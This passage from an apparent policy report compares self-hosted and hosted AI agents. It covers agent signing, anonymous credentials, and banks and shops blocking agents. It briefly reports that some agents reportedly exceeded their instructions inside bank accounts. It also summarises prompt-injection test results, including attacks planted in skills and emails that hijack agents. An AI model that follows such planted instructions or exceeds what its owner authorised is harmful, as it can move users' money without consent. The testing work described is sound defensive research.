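With only 30 cases, differences of a few points mean little. The larger gaps suggest that both model and software matter. Within OpenClaw, the choice of model changed the rate by 53 points. With GPT-5.4, switching from OpenClaw to NemoClaw cut the rate by 27 points, though the agent completed slightly fewer legitimate tasks.

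*SkillJect* (2026) tested attacks through skills on both OpenClaw and Claude Code. Crude attacks failed against every model on OpenClaw, but automatically refined attacks worked on both agents. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was relatively resistant on each. Both agents run on the user's machine, so this study also compares software rather than hosts.

Researchers already have most of what they need for a proper comparison. *LivePI* (2026) ran OpenClaw on a rented server under realistic conditions, because simulations can miss details such as an account's real contacts and whether an email is delivered. *ClawSafety* (2026) ran 120 test cases, each on a fresh machine, and counted an attack as successful only if the agent fully completed the harmful action. Running the same cases on Muse or dots would be harder, because outsiders can't choose those agents' models or switch off their filters one at a time.

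### Detection across many users

A large host can notice that the same strange email has reached thousands of its customers, while a self-hoster sees a single copy and has nothing to compare it with. Suppose an attacker sends such an email to 100,000 of the host's customers, and it hijacks 0.1% of the agents that read it. If the host recognises the attack after 1,000 agents have read the email and blocks the remaining copies, it should expect one hijacking instead of 100.

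The company that supplies the model may be able to do some of this for self-hosters, because the planted text passes through its servers too. But it would have less context than a host, as the Cowork flaw showed, and customers might object to it searching their agents' mail for attacks. Self-hosters could also share lists of hostile pages and messages, but these could lose ground to large hosts' own filters, as the volunteers' blocklists did in email.

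Neither Anthropic's system card nor the independent tests measure how many attacks a host catches by comparing data across its users, so the size of this advantage is unknown. The advantage would be greatest against mass mailings and close to nothing against an attacker who writes one email for one victim.

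## Signed requests and registries for agents

The owner of a self-hosted agent can now sign its web requests for little more than the price of a domain name. A website can then recognise the agent wherever it runs, but websites and the companies that screen their traffic still choose which signatures to trust, and may turn the agent away. A household has few ways to earn that trust, so it may still find a good reputation harder to build than a large host does.

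### How sites tell bots from people

Websites have long judged automated visitors by name, IP address and behaviour. The name comes from the user-agent header, a line of text that the visiting software sends to identify itself and that anyone can copy. In May 2025, Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth, a system of signed requests, and pointed out that agents often send Chrome's name because they work through a Chrome browser. An airline could struggle to tell a passenger from the passenger's agent, even when nobody intends to deceive it.

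To catch bots that copy another bot's name, sites compare a visitor's network address with lists that bot operators publish. These lists go out of date when operators change machines, and several customers of a cloud company may share one address. An operator can buy its own block of addresses, but *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) notes that this is expensive and that the block may come with a bad history. An operator could also agree on a password with each website, but this would be unworkable for an agent that might visit any site.

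Sites also look for bot-like behaviour, such as heavy traffic, very short gaps between requests and attempts to fetch an entire site (Rescorla and Barnes, *Anonymous Bot Authentication*, 2026). Other checks use a fingerprint, a combination of details about the visitor's browser and device. According to Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025), these methods already cause trouble for people who use a VPN or a browser's reading mode.

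Hosted agents make fingerprints less useful because thousands of them may run identical software from a small range of addresses, so an honest customer and an attacker on the same platform can look alike. People also now automate some of what they do online. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) mentions a chief executive whose browser summarises the news and an enthusiast who automates buying concert tickets. A site that blocks all automated traffic would turn both away.

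### How Web Bot Auth works

Web Bot Auth lets an agent prove that it holds a key published at a particular web address. It works in four steps:

1. The operator generates a private key and a public key, as the owner of a mail server does for DKIM.
2. The operator publishes the public key in a file called a key directory, normally at a fixed location on its own domain.
3. Before each request, the agent software signs parts of the request with the private key and adds an expiry time.
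4. The website fetches the public key, checks the signature and keeps a copy of the key for later visits.

Suppose the passenger owns passenger.example and the agent asks airline.example for its rebooking page. The request might contain the parts below, adapted from a sample by Meunier and Major.

| Part of the request | Example | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Page | /rebook | Names the page the agent wants |
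| Host | airline.example | Names the website |
| Signature-Agent | agent.passenger.example | Shows where to find the public key |
| Covered parts | Host and Signature-Agent | Lists what the signature protects |
| created | 1700000000 | Gives the signing time, in seconds since the start of 1970 |
| expires | 1700011111 | Sets an expiry time about three hours later |
| keyid | ba3e64== | Picks out the right key in the directory |
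| tag | web-bot-auth | Separates this signature from other kinds |
| Signature | abc== | Holds the signature itself, shortened here |

The airline's server rebuilds the signed text from the covered parts of the request and uses the public key to check the signature. The check fails if someone has changed the host, the key's location or the expiry time. But this signature does not cover the page's path, so anyone who intercepted the request could reuse the signature to ask for a different page on the airline's site until it expired. The agent can prevent this by signing the path too. To protect the contents of a booking form, it also has to add a digest, a short code calculated from those contents, and sign that.

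A short expiry time limits the damage from a stolen signature. Meunier and Major recommend no more than 24 hours. *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Cloudflare suggests about a minute, because it does not check for reused signatures.

The website identifies the agent by the address of its key directory, so the passenger can replace a key without changing the agent's identity. If a key is stolen, the passenger can remove it from the directory, but a website that saved a copy of the directory may keep accepting the key until that copy expires, which takes a day in the draft's example.

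If the directory is offline, only websites with a saved copy can check signatures. The passenger would therefore do better to keep the directory with an ordinary web host than on a laptop that sleeps at night.

### Where the standard stands

The IETF approved a working group for Web Bot Auth on October 23, 2025. The group was supposed to send a finished authentication standard for approval by April 2026, but it did not adopt its first draft, by Meunier and Major, until September 1. The practical guide *Web Bot Auth*, from specification.website, advises site owners to treat the system as optional for now because the details can still change.

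Companies began signing agent requests before the standard was finished. OpenAI was already signing requests from Operator, an early browser agent, when Cloudflare announced the proposal in May 2025. Amazon signs traffic from its AgentCore Browser with a single key for the whole service and plans to give each customer a separate one. Google published guidance on May 4, 2026 for checking signatures from its Google-Agent. Rijo reports that Google signs only some requests, calls the system experimental and tells sites to keep relying mainly on IP addresses and reverse DNS.

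A website can check signatures itself, but usually a company that sits between the site and its visitors does it. Cloudflare does this across its network. Such a company can fetch a key once and use it for many sites, and it also sees how each agent behaves on all of them.

The working group's charter, on the IETF's *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)* page, excludes reputation, identifying the person behind an agent, and detecting bots that do not sign. An earlier *DRAFT Charter* said the system should not create new "choke points" around the identity of agents and bots. In the approved text, this became a weaker request to take care to avoid "architectural bottlenecks".

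### Recognition without admission

Meunier and Major state that a valid signature does not show who runs an agent, whether it is harmless or whether the site has authorised the request. DKIM has the same limitation, since spammers can use it too. An operator with a bad record can move to a new web address, so sites have little reason to trust new addresses.

A missing signature isn't evidence of bad intent. Most browsers don't sign their requests, and specification.website warns that blocking unsigned traffic by default would lock out ordinary visitors. The draft lets each site decide how to treat signed and unsigned requests.

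Cloudflare's answer to that question, built on top of the protocol, is a "signed agents" category, which Lee announced in *The age of agents* in August 2025. To qualify, an agent must generally take directions from an end user, send signatures that Cloudflare can validate, and comply with Cloudflare's policy. The operator applies through a form in its Cloudflare account. Cloudflare lists accepted agents in a public directory, and Lee promised that large business customers would soon be able to set one rule for the whole category.

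The first outside members were ChatGPT agent, Goose, Browserbase and Anchor Browser. Cloudflare also included Browser Rendering, its own service for renting remotely controlled browsers. But it kept giving all Browser Rendering traffic a bot score of 1, the lowest possible, which marks it as automated. A site that blocks visitors by score could therefore refuse a signed agent without checking its signature.

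The list was open to software for self-hosters, since it included Goose, which the payments company Block designed to run on users' own machines. But if every copy of a program contained the same private key, anyone could extract the key and impersonate the program. Lee does not explain how Goose avoids this. Giving each user a separate key would be safer, but it would bring back the problem of deciding whether to trust each one.

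### One person, one agent and one domain

The passenger could do the technical steps in an afternoon with some help. They would need a domain, a key pair, a small public file and agent software that signs requests. Cloudflare has published free code, including an example extension that signs requests from a Chrome browser. The draft doesn't require the passenger to ask Cloudflare or anyone else for permission.

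The passenger could also rent a browser without giving up this identity. Meunier and Major describe an agent that signs a request and passes it to a remote browser, which adds its own signature. The website can check both signatures. The second shows that the browser forwarded the agent's request, but not that the agent's owner authorised the browser to act.

Getting onto Cloudflare's list could be harder. Nemethi (2025), in *Web Bot Auth, not for agents*, wrote that applicants needed a minimum volume of traffic, and that Cloudflare removed agents when their traffic dropped off and restored them when it resumed. Cloudflare may have changed these rules since. If they still apply, a household agent could meet every other condition and fail to qualify because it books only a few flights a year.

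Without a listing, the agent has to earn each site's trust separately. By the same arithmetic as for email, it would need about 1,000 clean visits to show that fewer than 0.3% of its visits are abusive. If the passenger's agent visited the airline 20 times a year, 1,000 visits would take 50 years. A company that saw 50 of the agent's visits a day across many websites would have enough evidence in 20 days.

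The protocol gives websites no way to share their assessments of an agent. Small website operators therefore stand to gain the most from a company that combines records across sites, but they would depend on its judgement. Cloudflare is well placed to be that company. It could gain power over an agent without charging fees or setting a minimum volume of traffic, because its record of the agent's conduct might be the only one long enough to be useful.

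A household also loses some privacy by signing its agent's requests. Many people share the signature of a hosted agent, but everything signed with the passenger's key comes from one person's agent. Websites that compared records could track that agent across sites. Meunier and Major advise against tying a key to a specific person for this reason. They suggest keys that represent a company, a role or an automated service, but a household with one agent has no larger group to share a key with.

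### Cloudflare's interest in the answer

Cloudflare sells tools that block bots, rents out browsers and computers for agents, and helps decide which agents its customers recognise. On July 1, 2025, it began accepting signatures in its verified bots programme and opened a trial of pay per crawl, which lets websites charge bots for pages. Rijo points out that a site cannot charge a crawler without identifying it.

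Cloudflare also publishes much of the data on how serious the bot problem is. rud.is (2026), a blog by someone who does internet-wide measurement, cites Davi Ottenheimer's analysis of the company's claim that bots make about 58% of web requests. Ottenheimer argues that this figure covers only requests for HTML pages, and that Cloudflare's own dashboard shows that people generate about two-thirds of all traffic. Both figures could be accurate, but bots are the majority only in the first.

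None of this shows that Cloudflare treats rivals unfairly. Amazon and Google also run hosted agents or browsers, and their employees helped write the drafts. Still, a website owner may reasonably wonder whether Cloudflare, which rents out browsers, should also judge its competitors' browsers.

### An allowlist with an owner

Some developers saw the signed-agent list as an attempt to control access to the web. In *Cloudflare's Signed Agents System Criticized as Internet Gatekeeping*, positiveblue calls it "vendor approval not an internet protocol". Nemethi considers signatures the right foundation and accepts that a curated list helps Cloudflare's customers, but argues that new and niche agents start at a disadvantage if one company issues the only widely accepted mark of good conduct.

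Nemethi published this criticism in August 2025. That October, Cloudflare's *Beyond IP lists* (2025) proposed a format that anyone can use to publish a competing list. A registry in this format is a plain text file containing the addresses of key directories. Its owner can put it on GitHub or send it as an email attachment, and a website can import several registries at once. Cloudflare publishes its own list this way.

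A registry can include "agent cards" that give an operator's contact details, the agent's purpose and the number of requests to expect. In *Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth*, Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier (2026) warn that operators write these cards themselves, so sites must not treat the contents as verified. The draft, which was still an individual proposal in late October 2026, also lets a registry require a login, so the agent's user might not be able to check whether the agent was listed.

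The registry format is open, so an association of self-hosters could publish its own list now, but websites would have little reason to use it. For the list to be useful, the association would have to investigate complaints and remove abusive members, and websites would have to know about the list and trust it. A shop that already uses Cloudflare's list may see little benefit in adding a few thousand household agents. The volunteers who ran email blocklists faced a similar problem once large providers could offer better filters.

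Each site sets its own policy, as Cloudflare's defenders can also point out, and could admit the passenger's agent without asking Cloudflare. But most small sites are unlikely to write rules for individual agents, so the default settings would apply in most cases. The critics' argument is strongest if Cloudflare's defaults favour listed agents over similar unlisted ones. A researcher could test for this by sending the same requests to many sites from a listed agent, an unlisted signed agent and an unsigned one.

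### Credentials that do not depend on size

Another reply to the critics is that websites could accept a credential instead of judging each operator. The credential would show that someone the site trusts has vouched for the visitor, or that the visitor is within a fair limit. Households and customers of a large host could hold the same credential.

| Credential | Who issues it | What the site learns | What discourages resale | Where control could settle |
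|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rate-limited token | A token issuer, once another body has vouched for the user | The visitor has some allowance left | A limit on tokens per user | Whoever vouches, and the issuer |
| Anonymous bot endorsement | A body that vets bots | Which body vetted the bot | Registration costs and limits at each site | The few bodies that most sites accept |
| Personhood credential | A government or other trusted institution | The holder is a person, under a name used only on that site | One credential per person from each issuer | Issuers that sites require |
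| Agent identifier | Usually the company that deploys the agent | Which agent is acting, and perhaps its history | A signature can expose copies, but not a willing seller | Deployers, and services that require identifiers |

### Anonymous tokens

Privacy Pass, an IETF protocol, issues tokens that a website can check without learning who received them. In Cloudflare's proposal for agents, the user logs in to an AI platform, which vouches for them and limits them to, for example, 100 tokens an hour. A separate issuer signs the tokens. If the platform vouches for too many users, the issuer can stop trusting it.

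A blind signature keeps the token anonymous. In a simplified version, the issuer has a public key made up of the numbers N and e, and a private key d. The user's software picks a random serial number and turns it into a number m. It then hides m by choosing another random number r and sending the issuer

m · rᵉ mod N.

The issuer raises the blinded value m · rᵉ mod N to the power d and returns mᵈ · r mod N. The user's software divides by r, leaving the signature mᵈ. When the agent later presents the serial number and signature, the website recalculates m and checks that (mᵈ)ᵉ = m mod N. The issuer never saw m, so it cannot match the token to the person who requested it. The website keeps a list of spent serial numbers and refuses repeats.

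These tokens have practical drawbacks for agents. Each takes about half a kilobyte of traffic to issue, so a thousand requests take about 500 kilobytes. An agent can't safely spend the same token at two websites, because the sites could compare serial numbers and learn that they had the same visitor. A site that catches an attacker can refuse the current request but can't cancel the attacker's other tokens.

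Two proposed extensions address some of these problems. With Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials (ARC), an agent receives one credential, makes many single-use tokens from it, and can present them to different sites at the same time. With Anonymous Credit Tokens (ACT), the credential contains a hidden counter. The server lowers the counter after each request and issues a replacement credential, so the agent must finish one request before starting the next.

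In their basic forms, ARC and ACT can make an agent more dependent on the issuer, because a website needs the issuer's private key to check a credential. A credential issued by Cloudflare, for example, would work only on sites behind Cloudflare. Other versions let any site check a credential with a public key, but require more computation.

A self-hoster also needs someone to vouch for them. An OpenClaw user has no agent host, but usually has an account with the company that supplies the model. That company could vouch for the user, as could an internet provider or a newspaper the user subscribes to. The user could keep the agent at home but would still need a good relationship with at least one acceptable company.

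### Who may vouch, and for how many

In June 2026 Cloudflare announced a project with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify to develop Private Access Control Tokens (PACT). The Next Web's *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* reports that the tokens would show that a visitor is either a person or an authorised agent. Mozilla writes in *Keeping the web open and private in the bot era* that it wants any site to be able to vouch for its users. For example, a VPN company could vouch for each subscriber, and cryptography could hide which company had done so.

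rud.is accepts most of the cryptography but objects that the partners had not said who would be allowed to issue tokens. The post also predicts that an optional token will gradually become compulsory. Suppose a site gets 1,000 visits, 200 of them abusive, and nobody has a token. If 80% of the honest visitors start using tokens and the abusers don't, 160 honest visits and 200 abusive ones remain without them. The abusive share of visits without a token rises from 20% to about 56%, although nobody has changed their behaviour. A site owner would have good reason to become stricter, and the passenger's agent would face more refusals.

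Abusers could probably get tokens too, which would weaken this effect. rud.is predicts that people will collect tokens in bulk and sell them. Issuers could respond by giving tokens only to approved devices, as Apple already does. That would make resale harder, but it would let device makers decide which hardware qualifies, and a home-built server might not. Mozilla opposes device checks for much the same reason.

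Rescorla and Barnes propose a version for bots in general. A bot first registers with an "anchor", a body that might check that the bot's operator owns a domain or has paid $100. The anchor gives the bot an endorsement. At each new site, the bot shows that it holds an endorsement by using a zero-knowledge proof, which reveals nothing beyond that fact. The site or a company working for it then issues a credential with a usage limit. A code tied to the site and the time period stops the bot from using the same endorsement to claim a second allowance there in that period.

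The site cannot tell one bot from another under the same anchor. Rescorla and Barnes consider this an advantage because it would stop a shop from singling out a price-comparison bot, or a housing site from blocking one that checks for discrimination. But the site also cannot keep a list of banned bots or audit what a particular bot did. Cloudflare's Hashed User ID makes the opposite trade-off by letting a site act against one account.

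The limits work best when an abuser concentrates on one website. Suppose an endorsement costs $100 and every site allows each endorsement 200 requests a day. Sending 100,000 requests a day to one shop would then take 500 endorsements, which cost $50,000, while spreading those requests evenly over 500 shops would take only one. As Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge, two bots that visit different sites can also share an endorsement without exceeding any site's limit. Someone could therefore sell an endorsement and still use it in full, as could the buyer.

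A flat fee would remove most of the passenger's disadvantage of being small, since a company would pay the same amount for the same allowance. But the passenger would not want to pay 20 anchors. Rescorla and Barnes say that bots need a small set of credentials that most sites accept, which is easiest to arrange with only a few anchors. They compare this to the small number of authorities that issue security certificates for millions of websites. An anchor could refuse to register the passenger, and if most sites used the same few anchors, the passenger would have few alternatives. The proposal is at an early stage and has had little security analysis.

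### Personhood credentials and agent identifiers

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes that each issuer give a person at most one credential. The holder would appear under a different pseudonym on each service, and neither the issuer nor the services could link those pseudonyms, even if they worked together. Governments or other trusted institutions could issue the credentials.

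Adler and colleagues suggest that people could also use these credentials to show that an agent acts for a real person. The airline could then give each person the same allowance, whether their agents ran at home or in Meta's cloud. If an agent misbehaved, the airline could block its owner's pseudonym, and the owner could not simply get a new one from the same issuer. This would suit household agents better than a reputation based on volume, because people who rarely travelled would be treated the same as everyone else.

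People could still sell or lend their credentials. The seller would risk losing access to every site where the buyer misbehaved, but someone who rarely used those sites might not care. Requiring people to renew regularly in person would make long-term sales harder, but would also make the credential a bigger nuisance to keep. Allowing several issuers would mean that one refusal didn't leave a person without a credential, but someone could then hold several. The limit on credentials per person would still be useful if the number of issuers stayed small.

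*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell et al., 2024) discusses identifiers that show whether an AI agent is taking part in an interaction and which agent it is. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan et al., 2024) proposes attaching information to a particular instance of a system, such as its safety certifications or whom to contact if it malfunctions. The company that deploys the agent would be the natural issuer of these identifiers. Web Bot Auth could supply the signature, but someone would still have to verify the information.

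Such an identifier could help the airline find the operator of a faulty agent. It would not stop an operator from renting a well-regarded agent to an abuser, since the signature would still be genuine. It could also put self-hosters at a disadvantage if sites expected certifications that only large companies could afford.

Self-hosters can also leave the identifier out, because they deploy the agent themselves. Chan, Ezell and colleagues consider whether providers of computing power and online services could help in such cases, and discuss the risk of concentrating power. If a cloud company or payment service required an identifier before dealing with an agent, self-hosters could still run the software at home but would need that company's approval to do much with it.

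## Websites that blocked personal agents in autumn 2026

Most of the agents that websites publicly blocked in autumn 2026 came from well-funded companies such as Meta and OpenAI. In email, by contrast, large providers rejected messages, and small senders such as Fenollosa suffered most. An agent running at its owner's home may get through more easily because it looks like an ordinary customer, but there is little direct evidence of this, and some sites' rules also cover home agents.

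### Who blocked whom

Amazon blocked Muse less than two weeks after Meta released it. Bishop (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Meta's Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping* that Amazon first asked Meta to remove Amazon.com from the assistant entirely, citing security, privacy and transparency. Meta refused, and shoppers who tried to use Muse on Amazon began to get an automatic message saying the agent's access was unauthorised, as Kitson (2026) describes in *Amazon blocks shoppers who use Meta's latest AI agent*.

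TechSpot's *Amazon is blocking Meta's shopping AI agent* (2026) reported that Amazon also planned to block agents from Google and OpenAI. By mid-October, users were complaining that dots, xAI's Grok and an agent from the company Instinct could not use Amazon either. Slashdot's *Websites Are Closing Their Doors to AI Agents* (2026) includes these complaints in an extract from The Verge's October 17 report.

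The same extract covers blocks outside retail. The review site Yelp had told TechCrunch that it admits only agents that pay for its data licensing programme. Delta Air Lines was stopping agents from booking tickets, so a passenger with a cancelled flight would have to rebook by hand. Users also reported that Cars.com and Amtrak had stopped working with their agents. Those two reports are the weakest evidence of blocking, since a page redesign can stop an agent from working even if nobody intended to block it.

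By then, two large American financial companies had confirmed their own blocks. JPMorgan Chase CEO Jamie Dimon told investors on October 13 that the bank would not let outside agents into its systems. Charles Schwab, a brokerage, was blocking attempts to use Muse for financial transactions. InternetUA's *Необхідні обмеження. Банки США блокують ШІ-агентам доступ до фінансових рахунків клієнтів* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Gizmodo article, gives the fullest account of both decisions. Schwab's block was still in force on October 28, according to Cohen's *Schwab CEO says firm is blocking rogue AI agents from client accounts* (2026).

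| Site | Date in 2026 | Agents affected | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | By September 20 | Muse; later dots, Grok and Instinct, according to users | Security, privacy, transparency |
| Yelp | By October 6 | Agents that do not pay for its data licence | Payment |
| JPMorgan Chase | October 13 | Outside agents that retail customers use | Threats to customers |
| Charles Schwab | By October 17 | Muse and other agents that log in as the client | Nobody at Schwab or at home fully controls the agent |
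| Delta | By October 17 | Agents booking tickets | – |
| Cars.com, Amtrak | By October 17 | Various, according to users | – |

### Security

Schwab's chief executive, Rick Wurster, has made the clearest security argument: he objects to customers giving a chatbot their password because neither the customer nor Schwab can then fully control what the outside system does. A password usually lets whoever holds it do anything the customer can. An agent that only needs to check a balance could also sell the customer's shares, and an instruction planted in an email might cause it to try.

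Schwab is preparing to give outside models limited access through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for AI systems to use other services. The models will be able to see account balances and help with research, but not move money. This plan makes the security argument more believable, since a company that only wanted to keep rivals out would have little reason to give them any access. Schwab does have a rival product, an assistant called Charley that it presented in September, although Charley won't trade at first either.

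There is less evidence that agents have done harm in bank accounts. EconoTimes' *JPMorgan Blocks Some Credential-Sharing Services That Let AI Agents Move Money* (2026) cites an Axios report that some agents had reached customers' accounts and appeared to exceed their instructions. Reuters could not immediately verify the report. Tom's Hardware's *US banks scramble to restrict AI agent activity* refers to agents that entered accounts or attempted transactions in breach of policy. This differs from exceeding instructions, because an agent can break a bank's policy while doing exactly what its owner asked.

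Wurster receives a weekly report of blocked agents, and in October it listed only dozens of attempts. He takes this as a sign that people are not ready to trust AI with their finances. But the report includes only the agents that Schwab detected, and customers who have heard about the block may not bother to try.

### Liability

Banks also worry about who pays when something goes wrong. *US banks block AI agents amid fears of unauthorized access* (Sunil, 2026) reports that JPMorgan and others fear unauthorised transactions and financial losses. *Major US Banks Move to Block AI Agents Over Account Access Concerns* (Abdullahi, 2026) adds questions about credentials and permissions.

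For example, a customer gives an agent their bank password and asks it to pay the electricity bill, but the agent misreads the bill and sends ten times the amount. The customer never approved that payment, but the bank received the right password and has no record of what the customer asked for. Either could reasonably blame the other, or the company that runs the agent.

Shops face the same question over disputed orders, which are among the 14 problems Rijo reports from Cloudflare's paper.

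A large operator should have an advantage because a bank can sign a contract with Meta on who covers which losses, but can't do that with every household. Schwab still did not admit Muse, even though it would have had a rich and well-known company to hold responsible. If banks later admit agents whose operators accept liability, self-hosters will be at a serious disadvantage, since few could cover a large loss or buy insurance against one.

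### Commercial interest and accidents

Yelp's reason is openly commercial, but Amazon's is harder to judge. Its stated concerns may well be sincere, but it also earns money when shoppers browse its pages. Bishop describes the dispute as part of a wider fight over who controls the customer relationship when agents do the buying. The commercial explanation would look much stronger if Meta fixed every security and privacy problem and Amazon still refused Muse.

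In a short commentary, *Websites are closing their doors to AI agents (The Verge)*, the business adviser Neely (2026) points out that blocking agents costs a company little and gives it time. He suggests that the blocks could be a negotiating position, in which case companies would admit agents for the right fee, or that the web could be splitting into sites that admit agents and sites that don't. He thinks nobody knows yet which is happening.

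Other blocks are mistakes. Parvez (2026) notes in *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web* that sites can mistake an agent for a scraper, a program that copies pages in bulk. Operators of small mail servers are familiar with this kind of wrongful refusal. Neely warns that stricter filters could also make people prove more often that they are not robots. Meta has responded to the blocks on Muse by arguing that sites that turn away a personal agent are also refusing the customer behind it.

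Meta also made agreements with Walmart, Gap, Sephora, Best Buy and others to let Muse use their sites, and Shopify opened its network of online shops to AI agents. Meta, Walmart and the payments company Stripe are backing a separate standard for dealings between agents and businesses.

Meta's size helped it here, though it had not helped at Amazon. Walmart would have no reason to negotiate with a single household. An open standard could give a self-hosted agent the same access without a negotiation, but only if shops accept any agent that follows the rules. If each shop also requires an agreement with the operator, the standard will mostly save large companies from building a different connection for every shop.

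### Amazon v. Perplexity

In November 2025, Amazon accused the AI company Perplexity of computer fraud and demanded that Perplexity's shopping agent stop buying on Amazon's site. In March 2026, Amazon won a court order to block the agent. Slashdot covered both events.

The case bears directly on home agents because Perplexity's agent worked in Comet, a browser that people install on their own computers. It shopped through the customer's Amazon account at the customer's request. The judge still thought Amazon was likely to win, reasoning that the account holder's permission was not the same as Amazon's.

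The order was preliminary, applying only while the case continued, and a higher court can pause or overturn such an order, so it does not settle the law. But it weakens the most natural defence of a personal agent, that it only does what its owner is entitled to do. On the judge's reasoning, a site that has clearly prohibited an agent can keep it out of a customer's account even when the customer wants it there.

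The order was also against Perplexity, a company that supplies the agent and runs a service behind it. The judge's reasoning could apply to a customer who runs OpenClaw on a laptop too, but enforcement would be much harder. Amazon could close that customer's account for breaking its terms, but it would have to identify the customer first, and suing thousands of households would cost far more than suing one company.

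### Cloudflare's position paper

On November 5, Cloudflare published its answer to these disputes, a paper by Bryan Becker. Becker describes a remotely hosted agent as an intermediary between a user and a site. Virtual private networks are an older example, and a site that distrusted them could block them and ask visitors to switch them off.

Cloudflare argues that blocking agents will stop working once most traffic comes from them. Rijo notes that Cloudflare gives no figure for current agent traffic and no date for the change. Cloudflare does describe agents as the fastest-growing part of the automated traffic on its network, but their share could still be small. A brokerage that blocks a few dozen attempts a week loses almost nothing for now, so the argument depends on a future in which blocking agents means losing a large share of customers.

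The paper is based on what Cloudflare calls the Intermediation Principle. Under this principle, the business relationship between a user and a site, and everyone's security responsibilities, "must be upheld regardless of intermediation". A site should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable a person who comes through an agent as if they had come directly. For example, an airline should still be able to honour a passenger's frequent-flyer status or enforce a ban for fraud when the passenger uses an agent.

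Under the same principle, the agent and its operator must also be recognisable and accountable, because agents do not tire, can act in parallel and will keep going through obstacles that would make a person give up.

Both sides of the Amazon dispute could appeal to this principle of preserving the relationship, because they disagree about what Amazon's relationship with shoppers includes. Meta could argue that Amazon would have served the shopper directly, so it should also serve the shopper's agent. Amazon could answer that the relationship includes the recommendations and advertisements shoppers see, which an agent skips.

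Cloudflare also sets out a four-level scale of user identity. Sites need different amounts of information about the person behind an agent. A newspaper may only need to know that a thousand requests aren't all coming from one reader, whereas a bank has to know whose account it is opening. A graded scale could let the newspaper ask for less than the bank. Without one, sites might demand full identification even when they don't need it, which would make agents a way of tracking people.

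### Acting against one user

In the same week, Cloudflare's customers could see which agents visited their sites, block some of them only on pages with advertisements, and act against a single abusive user of a shared agent. Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) had introduced the tools for seeing and managing personal agents a day earlier.

The third control uses the Hashed User ID. A hash turns information, such as an account name, into a code that is hard to reverse. According to Cloudflare's *Follow the thread* (2026), the company generates the codes on its own network, and a site's staff can use them to investigate and block account abuse.

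Suppose 100,000 people use Muse at a shop, and 50 of them commit fraud. If the shop blocks Muse, it loses 99,950 honest customers, but it loses none of them if it blocks only the 50 accounts. The people behind those accounts may open new ones, so the shop also needs to make new accounts slow or costly to set up.

This tool could help self-hosters as much as it helps Meta. The shop judges customers by their account history, so an agent with one user doesn't need a long record of its own. The tool helps less on sites where people don't log in, because those sites have no account history to judge. It also gives Cloudflare, which generates the codes, a larger role in deciding which users sites can tell apart.

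A new group, the Trusted Agent Delegation coalition, will take Cloudflare's ideas to standards bodies. Rijo reports that the coalition will bring agent identity to the IETF, and that Cloudflare has not named the coalition's members. Without those names, it is hard to tell whether website owners, agent companies or representatives of self-hosters will have a say.

The coalition will not be the only group working on this. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, describes three groups that discussed related questions at the IETF's meeting in San Francisco. One works on OAuth, the system behind many "log in with" buttons, which lets a person give a program limited access without sharing a password. Another works on how software identifies itself across systems, and the third discussed how to trace what agents do on someone's behalf. Flanagan's main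 concern is what identifying an agent would mean for the person it acts for. This matters most for a household, where an observer who identifies the agent has nearly identified the person.

### What Cloudflare leaves out

Cloudflare's paper defines a personal AI agent as an automation that takes instructions from a human and works by controlling "a cloud computer or browser", so its main argument does not cover local agents. Cloudflare discusses OpenClaw, and agents that run in the user's own browser on the user's own machine, only near the end of the paper.

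The distinction has a good reason behind it, because an agent in the passenger's own browser uses the passenger's network address and usually sends the airline the cookies (small files that let a site recognise a returning browser) from earlier visits. The agent doesn't hide the passenger from the airline, so much of the case against intermediaries doesn't apply.

A local agent can still work all night, open twenty pages at once, and buy the wrong thing. Sites have almost as much reason to hold it accountable as they do with a hosted agent, but they are less likely to notice it.

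### Whether an agent at home gets in more easily

Websites can easily recognise hosted agents, even those that don't identify themselves, because few shoppers would visit from a data centre's addresses. Arkose Labs, which sells defences against bots, classes Muse and Instinct's agent as well-meaning agents that do not disclose what they are, but Amazon still blocked Muse.

Signing might have addressed Amazon's complaint about transparency, but Yelp wants payment and Schwab objects to agents using customers' passwords at all. A signature would only make it easier for Yelp and Schwab to identify the agents they want to block.

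An agent at home has none of these giveaways, but sites look at behaviour as well as addresses. Gradient explains that some systems score mouse movements and keystroke timing, and others limit visitors to roughly the speed at which people click. An agent that fills in a form instantly could fail such a test from any address. For this reason, one Slashdot reader went too far in predicting that agents would next drive the user's actual browser and become indistinguishable from a person.

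TinyFish, a company that builds web agents, mentions at least three studies from spring 2026 whose methods could distinguish agents from people, and even one agent from another. It also cites an estimate that verified agents make up about 84% of identified AI browser traffic. Because this estimate covers only identified traffic, it leaves out home agents that pass for their owners, so the true share of verified agents must be lower by an unknown amount.

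Even a good test of behaviour is hard to use against home agents while they are rare. Suppose a test catches 90% of agents and wrongly flags 1% of people, and one home visit in a thousand comes from an agent (all invented figures). In 100,000 visits, the test flags 90 of the 100 agents and 999 of the 99,900 people. The chance that a flagged visitor is an agent is

90 / (90 + 999) ≈ 8%.

A shop that blocked every home visitor it flagged would turn away eleven customers for each agent. In traffic from a data centre, where perhaps half the visits come from agents, about 99% of the visitors flagged by the same test would be agents. The shop can therefore block hosted agents and lose few customers, but for home visitors it would probably do better to show a challenge or do nothing.

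This protection would fade if home agents became common. If one home visit in ten came from an agent, the test would flag 9,000 agents and 900 people in 100,000 visits, so about 91% of the flagged visits would come from agents. Blocking would then look much more attractive to websites. Self-hosters may be getting through partly because there are so few of them.

The court order against Perplexity is the best evidence that sites will also act against agents in the user's own browser. The banks' rules are further evidence. JPMorgan objects to outside agents in general, and Schwab objects to agents that log in as the client, wherever they run. An OpenClaw user who lets the agent log in to Schwab breaks the same rule as a Muse user, even if Schwab doesn't detect it.

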